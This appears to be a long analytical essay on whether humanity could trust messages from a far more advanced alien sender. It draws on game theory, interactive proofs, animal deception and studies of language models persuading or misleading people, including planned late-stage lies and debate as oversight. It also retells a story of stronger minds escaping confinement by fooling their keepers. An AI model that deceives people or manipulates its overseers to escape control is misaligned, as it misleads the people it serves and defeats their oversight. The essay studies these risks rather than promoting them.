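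The simplest way for the engineers to lose by listening is to misjudge how likely a sender is to be treacherous. Suppose they think half of senders are treacherous, but the true share is 90 per cent. If they build whenever they hear "safe", their average payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 0.27 × 30, or −1.1, which is worse than if they had not asked.

People could also fail to think of a possibility. Bayes' rule only moves confidence among the explanations they have considered. If they allow only for honest senders and senders that lie about reactors, they will read a long series of true answers as proof of honesty, even if the sender wants the reactor built for a reason they have never considered.

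Marvin Minsky's *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) argues that aliens will think like us because all problem-solvers face the same limits on space, time and materials. If so, their tricks might resemble ours, which offers some reassurance. But Minsky calls his own arguments very weak, and even a trick based on familiar thinking could depend on physics or biology that humans haven't discovered.

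Limited reasoning is another weakness. Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) starts from the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies made a show of preparing to attack Calais, partly with a fake army in the Thames Estuary, and then landed in Normandy. German commanders had good reason to expect a trick, yet they overdefended Calais. Crawford's later slides add a story from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the general Cao Cao is fleeing and can take an easy road or an awful one. His enemy Kongming waits on the awful road and deceives him with an accurate signal, by lighting campfires there. Cao Cao thinks the fires are a bluff and goes that way, and Kongming catches him.

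Crawford explains such cases by assuming that people first take a message literally and then think only a few steps further. Suppose a reactor works best with 10 units of fuel, and the sender wants people to use 12. If people believe the sender, it should say 12. If they expect it to exaggerate by 2 and subtract that much, it should say 14. If it overestimated how far they think and said 16, they would use 14, more than it wants. The sender gains most by thinking exactly one step further than its audience, so it has to know how far the audience thinks.

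In Crawford's model, even a fully rational listener can be fooled. If most senders are simple liars, the listener does best to respond as if every sender were one, and a rare sophisticated liar can exploit that.

People can also be deceived because they rely on rough cues. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) studies players who know how others behave on average but not how they behave in each kind of situation. An earlier version, *Towards a Theory of Deception* (2005), illustrates this with a Brothers Grimm fairy tale. A goat tells her seven kids that they will know the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. This test works until the wolf learns what it is. The kids turn him away twice and tell him why each time, so he softens his voice and whitens his feet with flour, and they let him in.

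The paper's other example is the belief that people who look you in the eye are honest. Suppose half of all people are honest and always look you in the eye. The other half are manipulative and dislike doing it, so they do it only when they have something to gain, which is in one dealing out of ten. Someone who knows only these overall rates will conclude that a person who looks them in the eye is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 91 per cent, likely to be honest. But in dealings where a manipulative person has something to gain, everyone looks you in the eye, so the right figure is still 50 per cent. Ettinger and Jehiel's later paper, *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (2021), found that most listeners weren't cautious at the decisive moment if they had heard no lie before it.

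Finally, a treacherous sender might need to persuade only one group of people, and different groups can draw opposite conclusions from the same message. Crawford mentions models by Dixit and Weibull and by Roux and Sobel in which rational people who start with different beliefs move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Suppose a sender urges us to scrap our nuclear weapons. One group thinks a friend is four times as likely as a conqueror to say this, and another group thinks the opposite. If both groups thought the two equally likely beforehand, the first will now be 80 per cent sure that the sender is a friend, and the second 80 per cent sure that it is a conqueror.

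A large capability gap makes our limits in reasoning and imagination more dangerous, because a stronger mind can follow our thinking further than we can follow its own and can draw on possibilities we don't know about. The gap matters less when we misjudge how common treachery is, since the engineers in the example would have lost just as much to a sender no cleverer than they were. People also disagree without a sender's help, though a sender that had studied us could look for the message that divides us most. A distant sender that knew little about us would have to guess how many steps ahead we think and what we argue about.

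It's also unclear how much very deep reasoning about other minds helps. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) relies on an earlier finding that artificial agents do better if they can model what others believe, and what others believe about them, but gain little from reasoning beyond that.

### Noticing what you can't explain

A weaker mind may be able to tell that something is wrong without working out what it is. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated game in which one player, the proposer, repeatedly offers to share a sum of money, and the other, the receiver, accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything that round. The receiver can model only two sorts of proposer, one that makes random offers and one that is selfish but will offer more after a refusal. It can't model a proposer that takes the receiver's beliefs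 into account.

The deceptive proposer opens with a fairly generous offer, which a selfish proposer would almost never make, so the receiver decides that the offers are random. After that the proposer can offer very little. A random proposer is equally likely to make any series of offers, so the low offers never change the receiver's mind. The receiver accepts them because it believes that refusing wouldn't affect the next offer. On average the deceiver keeps 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expects.

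Alon and colleagues then gave the receiver two alarms. One compares its total earnings with what it should have earned from each type of proposer it knows. The other checks whether the offers look typical, partly by measuring how far the list of offers can be compressed, since a repetitive list compresses too well to be random. If no known type of proposer fits, the receiver refuses every offer for the rest of the game. This hurts both players, but because the deceiver knows about the threat, it has to vary its offers and pay more. The greedier of the two deceptive proposers reached deals with the receiver only when the alarms were lax.

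The alarms can be too sensitive. When Alon and colleagues made them very sensitive, the receiver mistook genuinely random proposers for deceivers and earned less. An honest, friendly alien civilization would probably do many things that fit no human theory, so people with sensitive alarms might break off contact with it.

People could adopt the same policy towards a sender by announcing that they would stop work as soon as its behaviour no longer made sense to them. This would put pressure on a sender that needed many years of help. It would do less against one that behaved exactly like a friend until a single decisive step, like the patient enemy in Sobel's model, because people would notice nothing odd until it was too late for stopping work to help.

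### Checking an answer you couldn't have found

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 works. The check is just as reliable if the person who supplied the numbers is untrustworthy or much cleverer than the person checking them.

Some claims have no obvious answer to check. A network is a set of dots with lines joining some of them, and two networks are the same if you can rename the dots of one so that its lines match those of the other. A sender could prove that two networks are the same by giving us the new names. Proving that they're different is harder, because the sender has to convince us that no renaming would work. Networks of 50 dots have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible renamings, far too many to try one at a time.

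Computer scientists solved this problem with an interactive proof, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited power and may be lying. Suppose the sender claims that networks A and B are different. The test goes like this:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The checker renames the dots of the chosen network at random and sends the scrambled copy to the sender.
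3. The sender has to say whether the copy came from A or from B.
4. The checker repeats this with new coin tosses, and rejects the claim if the sender ever gets one wrong.

If the networks are different, the copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough sender can always work out which. Suppose A is four dots joined in a row and B is one dot joined to three others. However the checker scrambles B, one dot will still have three lines, which no dot in A has.

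If the networks are the same, a scrambled copy of A looks exactly like a scrambled copy of B, so the copy contains no information about the coin toss. Any mind, however intelligent, could only guess, with a one in two chance of being right each round. The chance that a false claim survives 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

The checker could send all 20 copies at once, so testing a sender 50 light years away would take one exchange, or about a century. The coin tosses have to stay secret, because a sender with a probe that could watch the checker's desk could pass the test every time. The checker should also avoid any computer that the sender designed.

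*Arthur-Merlin Proofs* (Bun, 2023) gives the general definition. A type of question belongs to the class IP if a checker with limited time can test claimed answers in a way that meets two conditions. Some prover can get a true claim accepted at least two-thirds of the time, and no prover can get a false one accepted more than one-third of the time. Repeating the test makes both kinds of error as rare as needed.

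A theorem from around 1990, IP = PSPACE, shows that this method works for exactly the questions in a class called PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, even if the calculation takes longer than the age of the universe. They include many questions whose answers we could never calculate ourselves, such as whether the first player can force a win in some board games on an enormous board. They also include whether a program with limited memory could ever produce a particular output.

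The theorem also means that no question outside PSPACE can have an interactive proof of this kind. As *Permanent and Interactive Proofs* explains, this is because a computer with moderate memory could work through every possible conversation and find out whether any prover would succeed. A real sender also isn't all-powerful, so an honest one might know that a claim is true but be unable to answer the checker's questions.

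*Application of Information Theory, Lecture 9* (Haitner, 2011) distinguishes these proofs from "arguments", which are reliable only if the prover's computing power is limited. An argument might be good enough between two banks, but people would be safer with a proof when dealing with a civilization that has far better computers and mathematics.

### What a proof leaves out

An interactive proof could let us accept mathematics from a sender we didn't trust at all, but we couldn't learn from it what the sender wanted. A promise such as "We will send the medicine when you finish the station" is a claim about what the sender will do, which can't be expressed as a list of dots and lines. We could perhaps check a program meant to carry out the promise, but only if it ran on a machine we controlled.

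Side effects are a problem even for machines that people can describe exactly. Suppose the sender proves that its reactor, as described in a set of equations, will never exceed a certain temperature. The proof covers only temperature, so the sender could avoid mentioning the radio waves the reactor gives off if nobody thinks to ask about them. The equations would also come from human physics, and a civilization with better physics might know where they fail.

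A sender could mislead us by its choice of theorems. It might prove a thousand true statements about a reactor's efficiency and none about its safety. A true theorem might also be harmful even if a proof checker correctly confirmed every step, for example if it gave everyone a quick way to break the codes that protect banks and armies.

### *That Alien Message*

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes humans the stronger minds. It's set in a world where the average person is about as clever as a very bright person in ours. One day stars all over the sky begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. They stop about a month and a half later, after 4,194,304 flickers. People spend ten years studying the pattern before the next one arrives.

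The patterns turn out to be frames of a moving picture. Physicists work out some of the laws of a five-dimensional universe from a handful of frames. Millennia later, people realize that the beings in the picture are trying to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that they are living in a simulation and that its makers are powerful but not very intelligent.

Humanity decides to pretend to be stupid, and the aliens never suspect anything. When the aliens provide a way to reply, people study their psychology, persuade them to allow internet access and break into their computers. They then use a plausible story and stolen money to get one alien to mix the contents of some vials that arrived by post. The mixture builds tiny machines, which build better ones, until humans can act in the aliens' world. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humans.

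Yudkowsky's stated moral is that the theoretical limit on what can be learned from a small amount of data is far higher than people assume, and far higher than anything humans achieve. Each yes-or-no answer can at best be expected to rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so the answers to 33 perfectly chosen questions could identify one person among 8 billion. A sender might therefore learn more from a few faint broadcasts than we would expect, but only if they contained the relevant information. Many different psychologies are possible under the same laws of physics, so a civilization could understand our chemistry perfectly and still not know how to manipulate us.

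The story vividly illustrates how a much stronger mind might deceive a weaker one, but it gives the deceivers almost every advantage. The humans think about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, so one alien second gives them roughly 1,900 years to plan. They also keep the secret for half a billion years, and no faction warns the aliens or tries to make a separate deal. No real human society has come close to that, and we don't know whether any civilization could.

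The aliens make nearly every mistake a listener could make. They never consider that the creatures in their simulation might be cleverer than they are. They connect those creatures to a network that reaches laboratories, and they apparently have no alarm for strange behaviour and no rule against mixing unidentified chemicals. More suspicious aliens could have kept the simulation isolated and used it only for questions whose answers they could check.

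A distant sender would have plenty of time to think between messages, like the humans in the story, but the long delays would give it very few chances to test its ideas. A fast program running on Earth would be in a much better position, because it could see a person hesitate and then try again on the same person a second later.

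## Deception between unequal minds as observed

Yudkowsky could make the deceivers in his story as clever, and their victims as careless, as the plot needed. Researchers have studied real deception among monkeys, apes, birds and people, and by AI systems that argue for false answers. The cleverer side sometimes has an advantage, but a lot of successful deception requires no cleverness.

### Primates that trick their own kind

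Primatologists call it tactical deception when an animal misleads another with behaviour that is normally honest. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* describes a chimpanzee who heard an aggressive rival coming up behind him. Frightened chimpanzees bare their teeth in a grin, so he worked his lips until the grin was gone before he turned round.

*Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), by Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp, compared how often different primate species deceive. The sample covered 18 species from all the major branches of the primates, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*. Species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles most complex thinking, deceived more often. Bush babies and lemurs were among the least deceptive, and macaques and great apes among the most. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor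 the size of the group an animal lived in made a significant difference.

Byrne and Corp relied on incidents that many primatologists had noted over years of study, as University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* explains, and didn't test the animals themselves. They adjusted for how much attention each species had received, but this can't remove every bias. An observer who expects apes to be cunning may see a trick where the same behaviour in a lemur would look like an accident. The pattern may also have another cause. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* uses a mathematical model to argue that when animals help only those who help them, cheats can benefit as long as cheating stays fairly rare. Species that cooperate in more ways should then deceive more, whatever the size of their brains.

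These animals mostly deceived their own kind, so the deceiver and the victim had similar brains. That is the study's main limitation as evidence about contact with a more advanced civilization. The study suggests that cleverer species try more tricks, but it doesn't show whether a clever animal succeeds more often against a less clever one.

Sometimes a less intelligent animal deceives a more intelligent one. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* describes a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo who hid stones near the visitors' area, some of them under heaps of hay, and threw them when people came within range. The visitors presumably reasoned better than he did, but they weren't expecting an ambush.

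### Cuckoos and their hosts

A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, and the cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs out. Cuckoo eggs can look remarkably like the host's own, and *Parasitic Bird Fights Evolutionary Arms Race… With Itself* (Yong, 2013) shows rows of matching pairs. The resemblance evolved without any cuckoo planning it, because hosts threw out the eggs that stood out and the better copies survived.

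Fish can deceive other fish too. According to The Independent, the cuckoo catfish of Lake Tanganyika slips its eggs among those of a fish that carries its young in its mouth, where the young catfish eat the host's offspring. Greater intelligence is not a plausible explanation for the catfish's success.

Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), suggested that unequal stakes can decide such contests. They called this the life-dinner principle, because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox that loses the race can still have cubs later, so natural selection acts more strongly on rabbits to run fast. A cuckoo likewise has more at stake than its host. All of a cuckoo's ancestors had to fool a host to leave descendants, while many of the host's ancestors may never have met a cuckoo.

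A host's defences can also harm it. Suppose a bird that accepts a cuckoo's egg loses its whole brood of four. A bird that rejects cuckoo eggs always saves its brood, but in one out of ten nests without a cuckoo egg, it throws out one of its own eggs by mistake. If cuckoos visit 2 per cent of nests, rejecting eggs saves an average of 0.08 chicks per nest and loses 0.098, so birds that accept every egg do better. If cuckoos visit 10 per cent of nests, rejecting eggs saves 0.4 and loses 0.09, so birds that reject them do better.

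Some hosts have evolved good defences, and some cuckoos have evolved ways round them. Rebecca Kilner, interviewed in The Naked Scientists' *Crafty cuckoos in coevolution arms race*, found that in Australia the mimicry has spread from the eggs to the chicks' appearance and calls. Other hosts have hardly any defence. The little bee-eaters of Africa, described in Yong's article, seem to accept any egg, however odd it looks.

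Specialization can therefore matter more than general intelligence. A self-copying message might fool us much as a cuckoo's egg fools a warbler. But *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* describes strains of cuckoo that each specialize in particular hosts, and an egg that fools one host may look wrong to another. Similarly, a message that had evolved to persuade other species might seem absurd to humans.

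Humanity could lose everything to a treacherous sender that stood to lose only a relay station, but these unequal stakes don't by themselves create the defences that the life-dinner principle predicts. Rabbits are fast because slower rabbits died over many generations, and no human population has ever survived a deceptive message from space and passed on what it learned.

### People judging lies

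People are poor at spotting lies. In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognized 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies.

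At those rates, a judge's suspicion is very weak evidence. If one statement in ten were a lie, a typical judge's calling a statement a lie would raise the probability that it was one from 10 to only about 12 per cent.

Greater ability doesn't seem to help people detect lies much. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) combined 108 studies with 16,537 subjects and found no significant link between accuracy and education, experience, age or confidence. Police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were right about 55.5 per cent of the time, and other people about 54.2 per cent.

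In a second analysis, which Science News' *Lie defectives* reported, Bond and DePaulo found that whether a lie succeeded depended more on the liar than on the judge. An honest appearance, rather than intelligence as such, helped liars succeed. People believed liars who seemed credible more often than they believed truth-tellers who didn't. Earlier research had found that baby-faced people seem credible whatever they say.

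*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), by Maria Hartwig and Bond, tested whether these poor results arise because people look for the wrong signs or because there are few signs to find. The evidence favoured the second explanation. People mostly rely on roughly the right signs, but lying changes behaviour very little. If so, a cleverer judge would gain little by watching more closely, just as an all-powerful prover can't tell two identical networks apart after someone has scrambled them.

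Most of these experiments involved short statements by strangers, and the judges couldn't look anything up. Investigators who can compare a story with documents or other witnesses are better placed to detect a lie. A written message from another star would not reveal the sender's face or nervousness, so people would have to rely on checking its contents.

### Language models as persuaders

The program Turchin imagines would have to persuade people to help it. The closest thing anyone has studied is a language model, an AI system that learns from text and can hold a conversation.

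In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz experiment. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

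| Who took part in the chat | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the truth | Correct answers when the persuader argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| A human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right, so the model was better than the paid humans at both helping and misleading. Its advantage was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank with practice by roughly one point per question. People became less willing to follow its wrong advice but remained about as willing to follow its right advice. However, the model lied at random moments, whereas a sender could choose when to lie.

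Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested whether bigger models persuade better, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with an extra 1.6 percentage points of opinion change. If that trend continued, an extra 16 points would take ten billion times as much computing. The trend may not continue, and size wasn't the most important factor even in these experiments. Two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to be the same size, but had different later training, differed by 3.5 points in how much they changed opinions.

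The most persuasive models generally made the largest number of factual claims, and these claims tended to be less accurate. But lying didn't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better.

In the same experiments, a conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model. This is mildly reassuring if contact is by signal only, unless the signal contains a program that can hold a conversation on Earth.

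By 2026, models were also more persuasive than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political topics, spent about eight hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 13 for models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

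Much of this advantage came from speed. The models replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' pace and message length, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Among people who answered a follow-up survey, typically ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A sender that needed decades of work from people would therefore have to keep persuading them.

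Listeners were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### True statements, false conclusions

Arguing for the truth may give a persuader less advantage than one would hope. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. In an experiment with 814 people, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when arguing against it. The difference in size was not statistically significant, even though almost all the theories were false.

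With another 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued for one. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really argue for it. In the others it could still mislead with true statements, for example by picking out suspicious facts and leaving out the context. Checking each of a sender's statements would therefore help but wouldn't be enough.

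A more capable model didn't always deceive people more. In a later experiment with four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points.

Costello and colleagues also ran a second conversation, in which a model corrected the false claims from the first. Belief then fell below its starting level. This is encouraging, but the correction worked because another source could identify the false claims and did so. If only the sender understood its reactor, people might have no other source to correct its claims.

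### A good record before a lie

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came close to testing Sobel's patient enemy, who tells the truth until the stakes are high. In one of their experiments, 203 students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The adviser argued either for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth it always argued for the wrong answer, and the researchers chose a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95 per cent confidence on average. The researchers told only some students the correct answer after each discussion.

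| The adviser's first four answers | Gave up the right answer, after learning the earlier results | Gave up the right answer, without learning them |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Feedback protected students from an adviser that had been wrong from the start, but it made them easier to deceive if the adviser had previously been right. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. Students' trust tended to start high rather than build up from a low level, and to fall only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

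People could probably check a sender's early help, for example by seeing whether a medicine cured anyone. If the sender was honest until the decisive request, its good record would make that request harder to refuse. But people would get no feedback on its account of a war 1,000 light years away, so they might go on believing it for no good reason.

In an earlier experiment with feedback, students who had received four wrong answers could tell that the adviser was often wrong, but not why. As explanations, they rated honest mistakes at 5.7 and deliberate deception at 5.9 on a seven-point scale. A deceptive sender could therefore pass off a failed lie as a mistranslation.

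Other students saw only a one-line hint naming the supposed answer. On the fifth question, 17 per cent of them abandoned the right answer, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation, so an unexplained instruction from space might be fairly easy to resist. A long message with detailed arguments would fall somewhere between a hint and a conversation, but we can't tell from these experiments where.

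### Two advisers instead of one

In these experiments, nobody argued against the persuader. In a debate, two strong advisers argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people judging unfamiliar scientific and technical claims. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. People who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct. People who questioned a single adviser, which argued for either a true claim or a false one, did not improve on average, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

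Combining several people's judgments after a debate, weighted by how confident each person felt, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Group discussion added no improvement beyond that from the debate.

Debate was less reliable when weaker AI models were the judges, and hearing two stronger models argue can evidently leave a weak judge more confused. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but the score of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

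Debate can be most valuable when the judge knows little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate scored 0.14 higher than a single adviser on programming problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a stronger judge, comparable in size to the debaters, the advantage shrank to 0.03, mainly because this judge did better than the weaker one when each had a single adviser. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that when two advisers worked through their disagreements instead of arguing as opponents, the weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average and stronger judges did slightly worse.

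Gilster imagines a second message that tells us to disregard the first, which could give humanity something like a debate. But in Carro and colleagues' debates, one side always argued for the truth, and the two sides were equally able. Two senders might argue for different falsehoods or pretend to disagree. If they agreed on joint advice, weaker judges might find it easier to follow, but no opponent would be left to point out its mistakes.

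### Where greater ability helped

In some experiments with language models, greater ability gave the deceiver a clear advantage. The models misled people more often than paid humans did, and larger models were somewhat more persuasive, although a model's later training could matter more than its size. Among primates, species with bigger brains try more tricks, but mostly on animals of similar intelligence. Cuckoos succeed by specializing, and human liars by seeming honest. Education and experience did little to protect people from deception, but an opposing adviser helped. Prompt feedback also helped, unless the deceiver had been saving its lie for later.

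The widest gap in intelligence in any well-documented kind of deception is probably between human hunters and their prey. *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* (Moser, Buckner et al., 2023) discusses how hunters use mimicry, for example by imitating an animal's call to bring it within range. A deer can't ask whether a hunter might be making the call, and a deer that escapes can't explain the trick to the others. People could question a suspicious message and warn each other about it, so even a very intelligent sender might find us harder to fool than deer. But a deer also has no idea how much it doesn't understand, and the same might be true of us.

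None of this evidence comes from a deceiver with thousands of years more science than its victims. The language models learned largely from human writing and argued about subjects that humans already understood or were discussing. They were also older than the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The conversations mostly lasted minutes, and people who believed a falsehood lost at most a little money.

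It would be hard to design a better experiment, because researchers can count successful lies only when they know the truth. Quiz questions have known answers, and fact-checkers can look up political claims. But if a far more advanced civilization lied about physics that nobody on Earth has discovered, no human experimenter could check its claims.

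## Whether to accept an offer, and who would decide

People may be unable to check a sender's claims, and Hippke and Learned argue that they can also never be certain a complicated message is safe to open.

Simple messages are less of a problem. The astronomer René Heller made up an alien message as a public puzzle. Its length, 1,902,341 bits, equals 7 × 359 × 757, from which a reader could guess that the bits form black-and-white pictures. People could print such pictures and study them on paper, so only their meaning could do harm. A threat to blow up the Sun tomorrow, for instance, could cause panic whether or not it was true.

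A larger message would need a computer. It might contain diagrams too big to draw by hand, or the sender might have compressed it. To unpack a compressed message, people would have to run the sender's code, which might mean carrying out billions of instructions.

Carrigan suggested examining messages on isolated machines. Hippke and Learned imagine a stricter quarantine, a computer on the Moon with remote-controlled bombs beside it, and still think an intelligent enough program could talk its human keepers into releasing it. They reason that a quarantine with some chance of failing in every period will eventually fail. A 1 per cent chance each year, for example, would become a 63 per cent chance over a century. But this assumes that people keep the program running and never get better at guarding it. If they shut it down after ten years, the total chance would be just under 10 per cent. If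 the yearly chance halved every year, the total would stay below 2 per cent.

Hippke and Learned strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives, although they say that avoiding all risk would require destroying complex ones. They think the risk is "very small (but not zero)" and the possible benefit very large, but they don't calculate either.

Michael Garrett, an astrophysicist who led the recent revision of the rules for handling a discovery, told Cooper in January 2026 that the concern is "legitimate". He said much depends on whether a signal contains information, since a plain tone has no content that could hurt anyone. People might be able to study a download in isolation, but he thought one from a very advanced civilization would probably always carry some risk of an outside connection. He also suggested the download might be a friendly language model that could describe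 its makers' world.

### What the sceptics' replies leave open

Other writers doubt that a message could attack our computers at all. Leech calculated the odds that a sender could break into radio astronomers' software without knowing its design. Even if the sender had correctly guessed several basic facts about our computers, such as their use of binary code, it would have only about one chance in 10¹⁷ of making the software jump to the sender's instructions. Trying every possibility would take about 80 million years. The instructions would also have to be in a machine language that the sender had never seen.

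Shostak (2018), in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*, makes a similar point about compatibility. A civilization more than 40 light years away could not have known at the time that we had personal computers, and one more than 80 light years away could not have known that we had computers at all. Shostak adds that SETI receivers average incoming signals over seconds or minutes, which would destroy any message in them.

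Averaging protects us only until astronomers find a signal, because they would then want to record it in full detail. Leech's more reassuring odds apply to a sender that has to guess what computer we use, but in Turchin's scenario the sender avoids guessing by describing a computer of its own.

The largest remaining danger is a set of plans that people choose to follow. If people build a reactor because they want cheap power, the aliens don't have to break into anything. Shostak says aliens might also harm us just by giving us knowledge a thousand years ahead of our own, which could leave scientists with no purpose. He also says we might understand a real message no better than the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi would have understood a digital television signal, in which case it could neither help nor deceive us.

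### When accepting is worth the risk

Suppose an honest offer would certainly save humanity and a false one would certainly destroy it. People who accept will then survive only if the offer is honest, so if survival is all they care about, they should accept when the chance that it is honest is greater than their chance of surviving without it.

Turchin gives an example in which accepting is the better choice. If 99 per cent of civilizations at our stage die out, and a message is equally likely to save us or kill us, running its program raises our chance of survival from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. But if we had a 90 per cent chance on our own, running it would lower that chance to 50 per cent, and we would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that the message would save us before accepting.

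The rule is easy to adjust for less extreme outcomes. Let s be the chance of surviving without the offer, a the chance after accepting an honest one, and b the chance after accepting a false one. Accepting is better if the probability of honesty is greater than

(s − b) / (a − b).

With s at 90 per cent, the required confidence that an offer is honest would fall from 90 to 80 per cent if a false offer killed us only half the time. If false offers were always fatal and honest ones saved us only 95 per cent of the time, the required confidence would rise from 90 to about 95 per cent.

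Nobody knows s, our chance of surviving alone. Turchin's view that a self-copying message would be a bad sign for our chances adds little to the case for accepting, because that view holds only if the message is a trap, and then accepting is fatal. Suppose the message is equally likely to be honest or a trap, and our chance of surviving alone is 90 per cent if it is honest and 1 per cent if it is a trap. Our overall chance is then about 46 per cent if we refuse and 50 per cent if we accept.

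The sender could also try to lower our estimate of s, for example by inventing a danger that only it could protect us from.

People might do better to wait than to accept at once or refuse for ever. Suppose they have a 40 per cent chance of surviving alone and think the offer is 50 per cent likely to be honest. By the simple rule, they should accept. But suppose they can study the offer for 50 years before deciding, with a 5 per cent risk of dying out in that time, which the 40 per cent figure already takes into account. If the study would expose half of all false offers, and they accept unless it does, their chance of survival is 57.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if they accept at once. Waiting would be more dangerous in a real emergency or if the offer expired.

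Warnings call for a different calculation than offers. Turchin imagines a message telling us not to perform a certain physics experiment because it would destroy our planet. The warning might be true, or it might be a trick to deprive us of a technology. If the planet were worth 1,000 times as much as the experiment, we should skip the experiment even if the warning had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. A sender that understood this could use false warnings to stop one line of research after another.

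Borisenko recommends seeking contact with a benevolent civilization, rather than waiting for offers, as an inexpensive safeguard against disasters of our own making. People can search for one without committing to trust it. But if they came to rely on its help, the same rule would apply, and Borisenko's confidence that such civilizations are common would matter a great deal.

### If the sender could force us anyway

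Distrusting a vastly superior power can seem pointless. If it can do whatever it likes to us, refusing its offer won't stop it, so we might as well accept and hope it is kind. Shostak finds it hard to think of anything we could do for sophisticated aliens that they couldn't do more easily. He compares the idea to modern humans threatening Neanderthals with nuclear war unless they washed our cars.

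The argument has some force if the sender is already here. Suppose again that the sender is 50 per cent likely to be honest and that we have a 90 per cent chance of surviving alone. If a treacherous sender could destroy us whatever we answered, we would survive a refusal only if the sender was honest and we then managed on our own. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. Accepting would give us a slightly better chance of survival, 50 per cent.

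If a treacherous sender can do nothing without our help, our chance of surviving a refusal is the full 90 per cent. More generally, if q is the probability that such a sender could get what it wanted without us, our chance is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5q). This is higher than 50 per cent unless q is above about 89 per cent, so we would have to be nearly certain that a treacherous sender didn't need us before accepting the offer.

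The request is evidence that we would not be so helpless, because a sender that could easily do without us would have little reason to ask. The evidence is weaker if the sender is already here, since it might ask for help only because cooperation is less trouble than force.

A sender that depends on us at first may soon stop needing us, so distrust is most useful early on, when the sender has given us the least reason for it.

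### One acceptance may be enough

The decision rule treats humanity as a single person. In fact, as the Earth turns, many countries could receive the same signal, and the sender might need only one of them to comply. If each of N recipients has a probability p of complying, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

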